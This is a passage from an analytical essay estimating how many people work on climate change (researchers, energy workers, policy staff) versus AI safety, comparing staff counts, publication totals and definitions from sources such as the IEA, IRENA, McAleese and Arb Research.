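Climate research also grew faster than the author team in earlier years. Connors and colleagues found that the number of climate papers in the ten journals Working Group I cited most rose by more than 500% between the Fourth Assessment in 2007 and the Sixth in 2021. Working Group I's author team grew far less over the same period, and shrank between the Fifth and the Sixth. Connors and colleagues explain that travel grants cost money, suitable venues are hard to find, and a larger team is harder to coordinate.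 The IPCC did grow in its early decades, from about 100 authors in 1990 to more than 700 in the Sixth Assessment, according to Carbon Brief's *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades*, but it now seems large enough that adding more authors would be a burden.

The list isn't a representative sample of climate researchers either, and it isn't meant to be. In Working Group I of the Sixth Assessment, Africans made up 9% of the authors and review editors, whom the Bureau had chosen partly for regional balance, but only 2% of the contributing authors, whom the chapter teams mostly recruited for themselves. Europeans made up 39% and 53% of these groups, respectively. The percentages for contributing authors are probably closer to where physical climate scientists work, though they also reflect whom the chapter teams happened to know.

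Politics also affects who is on the list. The United States had 74 of the 721 authors in the Sixth Assessment and has 55 of the 664 in the Seventh. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the US weather and ocean agency, went from eight authors to one, whom the IPCC lists as retired since April 2025. Tandon connects this with disruption to the usual federal nomination process, after the Trump administration kept the US out of an IPCC meeting and told federal scientists to stop work on the assessment. Using IPCC authors to estimate the number of American climate scientists would therefore show a drop of about a quarter, much of which may come from the change in nominations.

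The 3,771 nominees are a slightly better clue, since a government or organisation considered each of them qualified. But the list is incomplete, because focal points hold back some applicants, and Slade and colleagues note that many countries nominate nobody.

O'Reilly, Vardy and colleagues attended twelve author meetings and conducted more than 200 interviews for *Inside the IPCC*. They describe the group of people involved in a report cycle as small and its influence on public views as "outsized". That influence may be why people so easily mistake the number of IPCC authors for the number of climate scientists. The author count covers the people who write an assessment of the field, so it should be compared with the author count of another assessment, such as the International AI Safety Report, rather than with the number of people who work on AI safety.

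## How many engineers and policy specialists work on climate change?

Most people whose work limits climate change have jobs outside research, such as designing wind farms, stringing power lines, insulating houses or drafting energy laws. Between 16 million and 39 million jobs are in parts of the energy system that help to cut emissions, depending on which parts are counted. Engineers and other professionals hold at most about 4 million of these jobs. Climate policy staff probably number in the tens of thousands, but nobody has counted them properly.

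### 76 million energy jobs, about half of them climate-related

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy supply and demand, publishes the broadest employment figures. Its *World Energy Employment 2025* (2025) estimates that the energy sector had 76 million jobs in 2024, about one in fifty jobs worldwide. That total is far too high as a count of climate workers because it includes coal miners, oil drillers and people who build petrol cars. The right-hand column below is a rough attempt to exclude them.

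| Part of the energy sector | All jobs, 2024 (million FTEs) | Climate-related (million FTEs) |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas supply | 12.4 | 0 |
| Coal supply | 6.1 | 0 |
| Low-emissions fuels, such as biofuels | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Power generation | 14.2 | 10.6 |
| Grids and storage | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Vehicle manufacturing | 17.5 | 3.2 |
| Energy efficiency in buildings and industry | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Critical minerals | 0.8 | 0 |
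| **Total** | **76.0** | **about 39** |

For power generation, the right-hand column excludes 2.2 million jobs in coal and 1.4 million in oil and gas. The remaining jobs are mostly in solar (5 million), hydropower (2 million), wind (1.7 million) and nuclear (1.2 million). The vehicle figure is the least certain. According to the IEA, electric cars and their batteries account for almost 40% of vehicle manufacturing jobs in China and 13% in advanced economies. Applying the 13% share to Europe and North America gives about 3.2 million jobs in total, not counting the rest of the world.

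The 39 million figure is generous. Power lines carry electricity from coal plants too, and cities would need them even if the climate were stable. Many people who install efficient boilers or lights would otherwise install ordinary ones. Excluding jobs in grids and efficiency, the total falls to about 16 million. But both figures leave out railways, farming, forestry and nearly all adaptation, such as building sea walls.

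The IEA counts jobs in full-time equivalents (FTEs). It includes direct jobs, such as building or running a power plant, and jobs at suppliers of key equipment, such as turbines. It also tries to include informal workers, whom official statistics often miss. It excludes jobs at other suppliers and jobs that exist because energy workers spend their wages.

Most of these numbers come from a model. National statistics rarely separate solar installers from other electricians, so the IEA starts from data on investment, production and capacity, and multiplies:

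jobs = amount of activity × jobs per unit of activity

For example, if a region invested $100 million in solar farms and each million dollars supported eight jobs, the model would estimate 800 jobs. The multipliers come from wage data, company accounts and academic studies, and the IEA checks the results against official statistics where it can.

The total therefore depends on which jobs are counted. In its 2025 edition, the IEA changed its definitions and model, which raised its estimate for 2024 by 6.7 million jobs compared with the previous edition. Most of the increase came from new categories, including efficient lighting and renewable heating in buildings. The revision was larger than the entire sector's growth in the five years since 2019, which was 5.4 million jobs.

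### Why two agencies disagree about solar jobs

The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) and the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, publish a narrower annual count that covers only renewable energy. IRENA's *Renewables Jobs See First Slowdown Amid Global Deployment Growth* (2026) gives 16.6 million jobs for 2024, up 2.3% from 2023. That is close to the 16 million above largely by coincidence, because IRENA leaves out nuclear power and electric cars but counts more suppliers.

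| Technology | IEA, 2024 (million) | IRENA, 2024 (million) |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 5.0 | 7.3 |
| Hydropower | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Wind | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Liquid biofuels | not separate | 2.6 |

(The more exact solar figure is 7.24 million, according to pv magazine's *Solar accounted for 7.24 million jobs in 2024* (2026).)

Much of the gap in solar probably comes from different definitions of a job. The previous edition of the review, IRENA's *Renewable Energy and Jobs* (2024), explains that the count includes indirect jobs wherever possible, such as making steel and plastics for equipment or providing finance. For hydropower, it includes only direct jobs. IRENA also combines its own calculations with reports from governments, industry associations and researchers, so its figures may not all use the same unit.

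IRENA and the IEA disagree on whether solar employment in China rose or fell in 2024. IRENA's estimate fell from 4.6 million jobs in 2023 to 4.2 million in 2024, though part of the fall may come from a change in its data or methods between editions. The IEA reports that solar added 310,000 jobs worldwide in 2024, almost three-quarters of them in China. These totals are reliable enough to show that solar employs millions of people, but not to track small changes from year to year.

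### Who does the engineering?

A climate scientist and a worker who digs trenches for solar cables each count as one FTE. To compare energy jobs with research jobs, we need to know what the energy workers do. The IEA published its first breakdown by occupation in 2025. The last column below assumes that the 39 million climate-related jobs have the same mix of occupations as the whole energy sector.

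| Occupation | All energy, 2024 (million) | Share | Climate-related, estimated (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 4.3 | 6% | 2.2 |
| Engineers and other professionals | 7.8 | 10% | 4.0 |
| Technicians | 8.6 | 11% | 4.4 |
| Skilled trades, such as electricians | 18.9 | 25% | 9.7 |
| Machine operators and assemblers | 13.9 | 18% | 7.1 |
| Office, sales and service staff | 9.7 | 13% | 5.0 |
| Manual and farm workers | 12.9 | 17% | 6.6 |

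At most about a tenth of energy workers do research or engineering at a professional level. The true share must be lower, because the international classification also counts accountants, lawyers and software developers as professionals. Including technicians, who keep equipment running and carry out tests, raises the share to 21%.

The mix of jobs differs between technologies. Managers, professionals and technicians hold 33% of power-sector jobs, against 27% across all energy. If professionals alone are over-represented in the power sector to the same degree, about 12% of grid workers, or roughly 1 million people, are engineers or other professionals. Solar relies more on manual work. About 46% of its workers install panels and 21% work in manufacturing, and around a quarter of all solar jobs need little formal training. In wind, about a quarter of workers are in manufacturing and 40% are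 in operations, maintenance and support.

A US state survey, the Rhode Island Office of Energy Resources' *RICEIR 2020 Report* (2020), gives a higher figure. Research, engineering and professional service firms account for 20% of the state's clean energy jobs, or about 3,200. But this share includes everyone at those firms, even receptionists, and excludes engineers who work for other employers, such as factories. Rhode Island is also a small state that makes few solar panels or batteries, and the share would probably be lower in a place with large factories.

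Research and development staff are a much smaller group than engineers. Neither agency counts them separately, but public spending gives a rough idea of their number. The IEA estimates that governments will have spent $55 billion on energy research and development in 2025. If each full-time researcher costs $150,000 to $250,000 a year, including equipment and support staff, that would pay for about 220,000 to 370,000 FTEs. The cost per researcher is a guess, and some of the money goes to fossil fuels or to large demonstration plants, where most of the cost is concrete and steel. Company laboratories would add to the total, but researchers are probably still only 1–2% of the 39 million. Some of them also publish on climate change, so they are already counted in the wider range of 100,000 to 250,000 climate researchers.

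### How many people work on climate policy?

Policy specialists are harder to count than engineers, because no agency models how many there are. Many countries combine climate with energy, environment or industry in one ministry. The UK's energy and climate department has a few thousand civil servants, but many of them deal with household fuel bills or old nuclear sites. A finance ministry official who designs a carbon tax may spend half the year on other taxes, such as alcohol duty.

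A few numbers in this table are firmer than the rest, which are guesses. The UN climate secretariat in Bonn, which organises the international negotiations between nearly 200 governments, has had about 450 staff in recent years. Climate Action Network, an international alliance of campaign groups, lists more than 1,900 member organisations.

| Group | Assumption | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 governments with the most climate staff | 1,000 to 3,000 each | 20,000 to 60,000 |
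| About 175 other governments | 20 to 100 each | 3,500 to 17,500 |
| UN climate secretariat | Its recent staff total | 450 |
| Development banks and other international bodies | 1,000 to 5,000 in all | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Think tanks and charities | 5 to 15 at each of 1,900 groups | 9,500 to 28,500 |
| **Total** | | **about 35,000 to 110,000** |

More than half of the total depends on the first row, so a staff survey of 20 governments would improve the estimate more than anything else. The figure for charities could be too high, because some members of the network are volunteer groups with no paid staff, or too low, because many large think tanks don't belong to it. The table excludes state and city governments, and company staff who report emissions or lobby on climate laws. Including them could easily double the total.

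Attendance at the annual UN climate conference, which the organisers publish, is a poor measure of the climate policy workforce. About 40,000 people attended the 2021 conference in Glasgow and about 85,000 attended the 2023 one in Dubai, but the workforce can't have doubled in two years. Attendance depends heavily on the venue and on how many badges governments hand out. Attendees include journalists, heads of state and business people looking for customers. Some delegates want weaker climate policy. The campaign coalition Kick Big Polluters Out counted 2,456 fossil fuel lobbyists in Dubai.

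Most delegates also stay no more than two weeks. If all 85,000 had worked for the full two weeks, their work would equal about 3,700 FTEs, assuming a 46-week working year. The delegate count includes many people who don't work on climate policy and leaves out most of the officials who write a country's building codes or run its carbon market, because they never attend.

### Should a solar engineer count?

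The estimate depends more on whether we count the people who put climate solutions into practice than on any of the uncertainties above. The middle estimate for core climate scientists was about 23,000 FTEs. Adding 4 million engineers and other professionals makes the field about 175 times as large, and adding all 39 million workers makes it about 1,700 times as large. These increases would lower climate change's neglectedness score on 80,000 Hours' scale by about 4.5 and 6.5 points respectively, both more than the 4-point threshold for preferring one problem over another.

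People who want to include the engineers point out that replacing a coal plant with a solar farm cuts emissions by the same amount whether the farm's designer cares about the climate or just likes the salary, so any measure of how much is being done should include such work. Leaving it out would make it look as if only a few tens of thousands of scientists and officials were working on climate change, when some of the largest industries in the world are already working on the solutions.

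The opposing argument is about what an extra person would change. If an engineer turns down a job building a solar farm, the developer will usually hire somebody else and build the farm anyway, so the engineer's decision has little effect on emissions. A government climate unit or a small charity is different, because its budget may depend on somebody caring about the problem, and a good applicant may do work that would otherwise not happen. On this view, the millions of solar jobs are a sign that the problem is getting easier to solve, but they are little help to a volunteer deciding where to work.

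The second argument is better for judging neglectedness, though firms can't replace people as easily as it implies. About 60% of the energy companies that the IEA surveyed in 2025 had trouble hiring because of labour or skills shortages, so a qualified electrician who joins may well speed up a project. Governments also shaped much of the market, so it is hard to say what it would do by itself. The IEA reports that US solar developers sped up projects in 2024 to qualify for tax credits, and that wind projects became uneconomical partly because governments cut their support.

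Policy could also change the number of energy jobs by millions. Under today's policy settings, the IEA expects energy employment to grow by 3.4 to 4.6 million by 2035. In its scenario for reaching net-zero emissions by 2050, the workforce grows by nearly 15 million. The scenario is a path to a target, not a forecast, but the difference of more than 10 million jobs is about a hundred times the highest estimate of the policy workforce above. An official who helps pass a law that creates even a small part of those jobs could have far more effect than one additional installer.

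A job count is also a poor measure of how much solar power gets built. In 2024 the world added 30% more solar capacity than the year before, while solar employment grew by about 2% according to pv magazine's figures from IRENA, or by about 7% according to the IEA. Rooftop panels create nearly three times as many jobs per megawatt as large solar farms, because each roof needs its own design, permit and sales visit. A country that switched from rooftops to solar farms could cut emissions faster with fewer workers, but a count that included solar workers would make climate change look more neglected.

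The groups are best counted separately. Researchers and policy staff belong in a count of direct effort, since most of their posts exist because someone decided to pay for work on climate change. Publicly funded energy researchers are a borderline case, because governments also pay them to make energy cheaper or more secure. The other energy workers are better treated as what 80,000 Hours calls indirect effort, which it usually counts under tractability.

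### The same test for AI

If an engineer who designs solar farms for profit counts as a climate worker, a consistent comparison must count AI safety workers just as broadly. Security engineers who stop hackers from stealing a model would count, because a stolen model could help someone build a weapon. So would product testers who look for dangerous answers before a release, and moderators who remove AI-generated scams and abuse. Most of these jobs would exist even if nobody worried about catastrophic risks, since companies want to protect their property, avoid lawsuits and keep their customers.

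Including routine protective work at large companies could greatly enlarge the AI safety count. Facebook said in 2021 that 40,000 people worked on safety and security there, many of them reviewing posts. By comparison, 80,000 Hours estimates that a few thousand people work on the most serious AI risks. Most of the posts they reviewed at Facebook had nothing to do with AI, so only a fraction of the 40,000 would qualify even under a broad definition.

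A strict definition also excludes some people who work on AI safety. Companies have a commercial reason to do some alignment research, because a model that follows instructions is a better product. A researcher who trains a chatbot to follow users' requests may, like the solar engineer, be reducing a serious risk, but the company would probably pay for the work anyway. A definition that excludes the solar engineer for that reason should also exclude this researcher, even if "alignment" is in the job title.

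## How many people work full-time on AI safety and alignment?

AI safety is a small enough field that one person can list the organisations working on it and add up their staff, which nobody has managed for climate research. The latest full count made this way found about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in September 2025. That is probably too low, because it includes few people at AI companies and universities. The total then was more likely 1,650 to 2,200, and wider definitions of the field give up to about 5,000.

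### The old estimate of 400

Until December 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated on its website that about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on reducing existential risks from AI, meaning risks of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. In *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working*, Benjamin Hilton (2023) explained why he had raised the estimate to 400, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. About three-quarters of the 400 did technical research, and the rest worked on strategy, governance or advocacy.

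Hilton used a strict definition that left out people still training for the field, and engineers whose AI systems might be useful to safety researchers but had another main purpose. He also counted only time spent on existential risks, so studying biased hiring software didn't count, even if the same methods might later help reduce those risks.

He made three estimates and combined them. One used the staff listed in AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field. Another adapted an estimate by Gavin Leech that included a share of academic computer science. The third adapted a list of organisations that Stephen McAleese published in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022).

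| Starting point | Technical FTEs (90% interval) | Governance and strategy FTEs (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76 to 536) | 151 (51 to 359) |
| Leech, with academics | 580 (125 to 1,848) | 100 (48 to 268) |
| McAleese's 2022 list | 267 (110 to 552) | 81 (36 to 193) |
| **Geometric mean** | **about 312** | **about 107** |

A geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product. It gives an unusually high number like 580 less weight than a plain average does. The two geometric means add up to 419, close to Hilton's published 400. Plain averages would have added up to about 460, so using geometric means made little difference.

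Counting academics made much more difference. The estimate that includes them has almost three times as many technical researchers as the one from AI Watch. A professor who spends a third of her time making neural networks more reliable may not appear on any safety organisation's staff list, and there could be hundreds of people like her. The three estimates probably also share some errors, since a small group missing from one list could easily be missing from the others.

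Hilton estimated that about 800 people worked in supporting roles. He took the ratio of all staff to researchers at organisations in AI Watch and applied it to the whole field. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% interval of 2 to 2,357 FTEs.

He spent about two days on this, while the earlier figure of 300 had taken three or four hours. He argued that more work wouldn't change anyone's decisions, because the field was highly neglected either way. He was right on the 80,000 Hours scoring scale, where going from 300 to 400 workers lowers the neglectedness score by only 0.25 points, and going from 400 to his upper limit of 1,000 lowers it by another 0.8.

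### The count of 1,100

The newer figure comes from McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). He searched the web, partly with an AI research tool, for organisations that focus on AI safety or contribute significantly to it. For each one, he looked at the team page, LinkedIn and published work, and made what he calls "an intuitive guess" at its number of full-time-equivalent staff.

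McAleese first reported 620 active technical FTEs at 68 organisations and 489 non-technical FTEs at 45. A reader then noticed that the table listed Apart Research twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs. McAleese replaced the two rows with one of 30, and the technical total is now 604. He also raised the non-technical total to 500 FTEs at 49 organisations, though his table still lists the original 45. Both versions give a rounded total of 1,100 FTEs.

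Grouping the technical rows by employer gives the following breakdown.

| Employer | Technical FTEs, September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Non-profits, start-ups and independent researchers | 332 |
| University groups | 131 |
| AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta) | 90 |
| Government bodies | 51 |
| **Total** | **604** |

Only 15% of these people work at companies that build leading AI models. The UK government's AI Security Institute has the most people in technical work, with 50, and another 25 in non-technical work. The European AI Office (50) and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute (40), have the most people in non-technical work.

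### Who is missing, and who shouldn't be there?

Some of the people in the count mostly work on something else. The non-technical list includes 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. A staff member told McAleese that the centre covers a broad range of ethics, governance and humanities topics, and that perhaps a quarter of its work is relevant to the risks from very advanced AI. That would be about 6 FTEs. McAleese replied that he had guessed the relevant fraction at each organisation and may have been too generous in some cases.

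He had earlier been more cautious. In a discussion of *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, he set the Leverhulme Centre's entry at 5 because many of its 21 research fellows also worked elsewhere. The entry grew fivefold in three years, probably because of a change in method rather than a change at the centre.

The same problem may affect the growth of non-technical work as a whole, from about 100 FTEs in 2022 to 500 in 2025. Some of that growth is surely real. McAleese found 45 researchers who used the "AI governance" label on Google Scholar in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025. But researchers choose their own labels, and many who study AI governance are interested in privacy or copyright rather than catastrophic risks.

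Other entries cover organisations that mainly train researchers or give them office space. The training programme MATS has 20 technical FTEs, the Constellation workspace in Berkeley has 18, and a similar centre in London has 10. Their staff help the field, but a count of researchers should leave most of them out.

The table lists three groups that ended their technical work in 2024, with 25 FTEs between them, but the total of 604 excludes them. A few organisations appear in both the technical and the non-technical list. Most of these, such as the forecasting group Epoch AI, have different staff numbers in each, so their staff seem to have been deliberately divided between the lists, not counted twice.

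The omissions are probably larger than the surplus. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley objected that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organisations, while many others do safety research at places that don't describe themselves that way, and some of them do little else. The researcher put the center's technical staff at about 18 FTEs, against 10 in the table, and pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing. The technical list has only one clearly Chinese entry, Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, with 10 FTEs.

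McAleese largely agreed and said he was using the staff of safety organisations as a proxy for the field. His count would entirely leave out someone who splits their time between testing language models on ordinary benchmarks and developing new alignment methods.

Another reader tried to estimate how many people McAleese had missed. McAleese's numbers for past years were higher in his second count than in his first. For 2016, the number of technical researchers rose from fewer than 50 to more than 100. The reader reasoned that if McAleese keeps finding people who were already in the field, the true total today is probably 50% to 100% higher than his count.

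This argument is weaker than it looks because McAleese had also changed how he modelled past staffing. In the older model, each organisation started with one FTE and grew steadily to its current size. In the newer one, each organisation has its current staff for every year since its founding, so DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it opened. Another reader, who remembered the field in 2015, thought it had at most 30 people then, while the model gives about 50. So part of the upward revision comes from the change in the model. An undercount of 50% or more is still plausible, but the better evidence for it comes from companies and universities.

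### How fast is the field growing?

The same assumption makes the growth rates unreliable. McAleese finds that technical FTEs grew by 21% a year between 2010 and 2025, and non-technical FTEs by about 30%. If his estimates overstate how many staff older organisations had in their early years, they understate the field's growth. His separate totals of about 300 technical FTEs in 2022 and 600 in 2025 imply annual growth of 26%, but this may be too high because the later list is more complete.

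In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, writes that the amount of research talent MATS deploys is growing at a similar rate, 25% a year. MATS is one programme, and the figure is only partly an independent check because Kidd also gave McAleese data on safety organisations. Still, a growth rate between 20% and 30% seems reasonable.

AI companies have grown faster. Kidd says the leading ones have doubled or tripled in size each year since 2022, and a reader of McAleese's post estimated that the number of researchers who make AI more capable is growing by 30% to 40% a year. If either is right, safety researchers are a shrinking share of the people who work on advanced AI, even though their number grows every year.

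### Safety staff at AI companies

McAleese's company entries surprised his readers most. He gives Anthropic 40 technical FTEs, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. We can compare these with Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey that names some of the safety researchers at each company.

| Company | FTEs in McAleese's table | People named by Arb Research |
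|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | 23 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 29 |
| OpenAI | 15 | 17 |

Arb Research presents these only as "some names", so the full teams must be larger. The lists include a few people who don't do technical safety research full-time, such as Zico Kolter, a professor who sits on OpenAI's board. But McAleese's numbers for DeepMind and OpenAI allow for almost no one beyond the people listed. One of his readers believed DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people.

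The Anthropic entry of 40 people also looks low. Arb Research lists 13 safety teams there, which would mean about three people per team. Some of those teams work on topics McAleese may not have meant to include, such as AI's effects on society or the welfare of models. Even so, three people would be a small team for a company that publishes so much safety research.

McAleese said he looked at each company's research agenda and publications, and tried to include only teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability (the study of how a model works inside). He said he might have undercounted safety staff at companies that were growing quickly, and that many other employees might work on safety some of the time, which together could add significantly to the FTEs.

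Arb Research instead estimates the share of all staff who work on safety teams at five large AI companies. The share is under 5% at one company, under 3% at two, under 2% at another and under 1% at the last. These are upper limits, and the number of people depends on the size of the company. At a company with 4,000 employees, a share of 3% would mean 120 safety staff, more than McAleese's entries for Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI combined.

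In a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) also roughly estimated company staffing, writing that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight." A large airliner seats 300 to 400 people, so this suggests a few hundred at most. McAleese's figure of 85 for the three companies is well below that limit.

A reasonable guess for the three companies together is 200 to 400 FTEs, compared with McAleese's figure of 85. Only the companies could give a precise number, and they would first have to decide whom to include. Staff who block dangerous requests or ban abusive accounts are on safety teams, but most of them wouldn't count under a narrow definition of technical safety research.

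Company numbers also go out of date quickly. A former OpenAI researcher said that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left, according to *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president in July 2026, while its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

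A merger like this makes it harder to count safety staff by team. A "safety" team's headcount can fall to zero while everyone continues with the same work, or managers can move people to other projects without outsiders noticing. Meta already worked this way in 2025. Arb Research describes safety there as "integrated into" research on making models more capable, and McAleese puts the company's safety staff at 5 FTEs.

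The total changes even more if we count everyone who trains models to behave well. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 FTEs work "in some sense" on *iterative alignment*, or improving a model's behaviour by repeatedly adjusting it in response to its outputs. Most of them are on post-training teams, which turn a model that has learned to predict text into a useful assistant. That group alone is almost as large as McAleese's technical total. Its members are comparable to solar engineers in climate work.

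### Is "a few thousand" right?

80,000 Hours starts from the count of 1,100 and says this may be too low, because the count covers only organisations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety. It doesn't show how it gets from 1,100 to "a few thousand".

The criticism of the 1,100 is mostly fair but goes a little too far. McAleese's list also includes general AI companies and ordinary university research groups. 80,000 Hours describes the 1,100 as people who work on existential risks, but McAleese told a reader that his technical organisations cover a variety of risks, including misuse. So some of the people he counted may fall outside the group that 80,000 Hours wants to measure.

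The 80,000 Hours figure of "a few thousand" could still be right, because the article was updated in 2026 and McAleese's count is from September 2025. If technical work kept growing by 21% a year and non-technical work by 30%, the 1,100 FTEs became about 1,460 by December 2026. Calling that "a few thousand" would be an exaggeration, but adding 50% to 100% for people missing from the count gives 2,200 to 2,900, which barely fits the phrase.

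80,000 Hours counts people, while McAleese counts FTEs. Many academics probably spend only part of their time on AI safety, so a headcount in the thousands is more plausible than the same number of FTEs.

### Should researchers' motives matter?

David Krueger, an AI researcher whose group is in McAleese's table, argued in a comment on Hilton's post that strict counts leave out many researchers whose work is technically indistinguishable from that of people who work "directly" on existential risk. For example, a strict count might include a researcher who develops a method for detecting deceptive model outputs out of concern about human extinction, but exclude one who develops the same method out of concern about fraud.

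Krueger also objected that researchers don't agree on which work reduces existential risk the most, and that whatever agreement exists may come partly from a small community whose members influence each other. He worried that emphasising how few people work on the problem would create an "us-vs-them" mindset. More AI researchers were becoming concerned about the risks on their own, and he wanted the field to welcome them instead of implying that they didn't count.

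The worry about alienating people is a reason to be careful with the number in public, but it doesn't make the number wrong. The point about identical work is more serious. If a method for catching lies already exists, the next person to join the field has less left to do, whatever its inventor's motive. Hilton left such work out as indirect effort, which is consistent only if we also leave out comparable climate work, such as that of a chemist who improves batteries for commercial reasons.

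Asking about motives is still useful. A researcher who cares about catastrophic risks will probably move to a different project if the current one turns out not to help, while someone who works on reliability for a bank will probably stay. A strict count is therefore a better guide to how many people would respond to a new danger. But Krueger is right that it understates how much useful research is under way.

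### A range for each definition

The table below puts these estimates together for September 2025.

| Definition | Basis | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment only | Part of McAleese's technical list | about 310 to 430 |
| Technical AI safety at listed organisations | McAleese | 604 |
| All AI safety at listed organisations | McAleese | about 1,100 |
| All AI safety, including people the list misses | 50% to 100% more | 1,650 to 2,200 |
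| The same, plus post-training and supporting staff | Additions from Arb Research and Hilton | 2,150 to 5,050 |

The alignment row is the roughest of the first three. It excludes organisations that McAleese classes under evaluation, security or forecasting, as well as the three that mainly train or house researchers. The lower figure also excludes interpretability. McAleese puts each organisation in only one category, so all of Anthropic counts as interpretability and all of the UK institute's technical staff count as evaluation, although both also do alignment research.

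The fourth row depends on whether 550 to 1,100 FTEs are missing. The companies could account for 115 to 315 of them. Universities could add about 300, if the gap between Hilton's estimate, which includes academics, and the one from McAleese's earlier list was unchanged in 2025. That makes roughly 430 to 630, before adding the missing Chinese groups and subtracting the surplus at broad institutes like the Leverhulme Centre. The evidence therefore supports the lower end of the 550 to 1,100 range better than the upper end.

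The range in the last row is wide mainly because of Hilton's estimate of supporting staff. The upper figure adds his full upper limit of 2,357, although McAleese may already have counted some of those people. The lower figure adds none of them.

Even the fourth row is slightly too broad to compare with climate researchers, because it includes campaigners and officials. Applying the same correction to technical work alone gives about 900 to 1,200 FTEs. That figure leaves out researchers who study AI policy and governance, whereas the count of climate researchers includes economists and political scientists.

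## How large is the gap when both fields are counted the same way?

Carbon Brief's climate database contains 1.6 million authors, and Stephen McAleese's count of AI safety staff comes to about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs). The resulting ratio of about 1,450 to 1 is roughly 100 times too high. Neither number is wrong in itself, but they measure different things. The database covers everyone who ever wrote something connected to the climate literature by a citation or two, including people who died centuries ago, while McAleese's count covers working time at known organisations in September 2025.

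The table below corrects the mismatches one at a time.

| Correction | Climate change | AI safety | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 million authors, all years | 1,100 FTEs | 1,450 to 1 |
| Count only people who published on climate in 2023 or 2024 | about 140,000 authors | 1,100 FTEs | 127 to 1 |
| Convert the authors to full-time work | about 23,000 FTEs | 1,100 FTEs | 21 to 1 |
| Add AI safety staff whom the organisation list misses | about 23,000 FTEs | 1,650 to 2,200 FTEs | 10 to 14 to 1 |

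Removing old authors makes the most difference. The last row still doesn't count both fields in exactly the same way, because the AI figure includes campaigners and officials while the climate figure covers only researchers. The row also depends on a rough guess about how many papers a climate scientist writes in a year. Comparing numbers of papers avoids that guess, since people can search for papers in both fields in much the same way.

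### Nearly as many papers on AI safety as on climate?

The Research Almanac from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory lists 11,829 English-language articles on AI safety from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at a US organisation, and puts the US share at 21%. That implies about 56,000 articles worldwide, or 9,400 a year. The Almanac's separate figures for highly cited articles imply nearly the same total, about 55,000.

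The strictest recent search found 14,000 climate papers a year, only about 1.5 times the 9,400 for AI safety. Even that ratio may be out of date, because 9,400 is an average over six years of fast growth. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, an earlier release of the data, reports that AI safety articles grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023, or about 33% a year. If they grew at that rate throughout 2019 to 2024, there were about 17,000 in 2024 alone, which would make AI safety the larger field by this measure.

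ETO defines AI safety broadly, counting any research that focuses on making AI systems do their job in the real world with few harmful side effects. This includes explaining a model's decisions, removing bias from its data and making it cope with unfamiliar or noisy inputs. A paper on whether a self-driving car can recognise a stop sign in heavy rain would count. The German engineering company Robert Bosch is eighth on the Almanac's list of companies, with 93 articles, and Baidu is tenth, with 76. Anthropic and OpenAI are not in the top ten, partly because they publish much of their research on their own websites.

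The definition is narrower in one respect. It excludes most public policy research, even on AI safety, so the total would leave out many people at governance institutes.

ETO's method also adds some error. Staff labelled a sample of articles by hand, then wrote simple rules, some based on keywords, and kept those that were right at least 74% of the time. ETO used these rules to label a much larger set of articles, trained a classifier on that set, and ran it on all the English-language AI articles in its database. ETO describes the results as estimates and says that the definition is broad by design.

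The country figures are less stable than the total. In the earlier release, roughly 13,500 of about 45,000 articles (30%) had American authors. The newer figure is lower, at 11,829, even though it covers a later period and American output was growing. The drop probably comes from a change in the data on where authors work, which ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes as more accurate than before. The change shouldn't much affect the estimate of 56,000, because the number of US articles and the US share both come from the new data.

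The climate figure of 14,000 comes from a much narrower search, mostly of titles. The wider search by Callaghan and colleagues, which found more than 40,000 papers for 2018, is a fairer comparison with ETO's count. If that number has grown by 7.3% a year, the average for 2019 to 2024 was about 52,000, or 5.5 times ETO's average.

This comparison probably overstates the relative size of the climate literature. ETO counts an article only if safety is its main subject, while Callaghan's search includes papers that mention greenhouse gases only in passing. So with broad definitions for both fields, the climate literature is perhaps three to five times as large as the AI safety literature.

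### A strict definition of AI safety

A 2026 analysis of three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, counted safety papers much more strictly. It used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019, by title and abstract, into four classes: AI safety, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. The safety class was for work on advanced AI and on systems that pursue the wrong goals, so most papers about stop signs would fall into another class.

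The analysis found 9 safety papers in 2019, or 0.3% of those accepted. In 2025 there were 744 (6.1%), and in 2026 there were 999 (8.3%), although the 2026 figure doesn't include NeurIPS.

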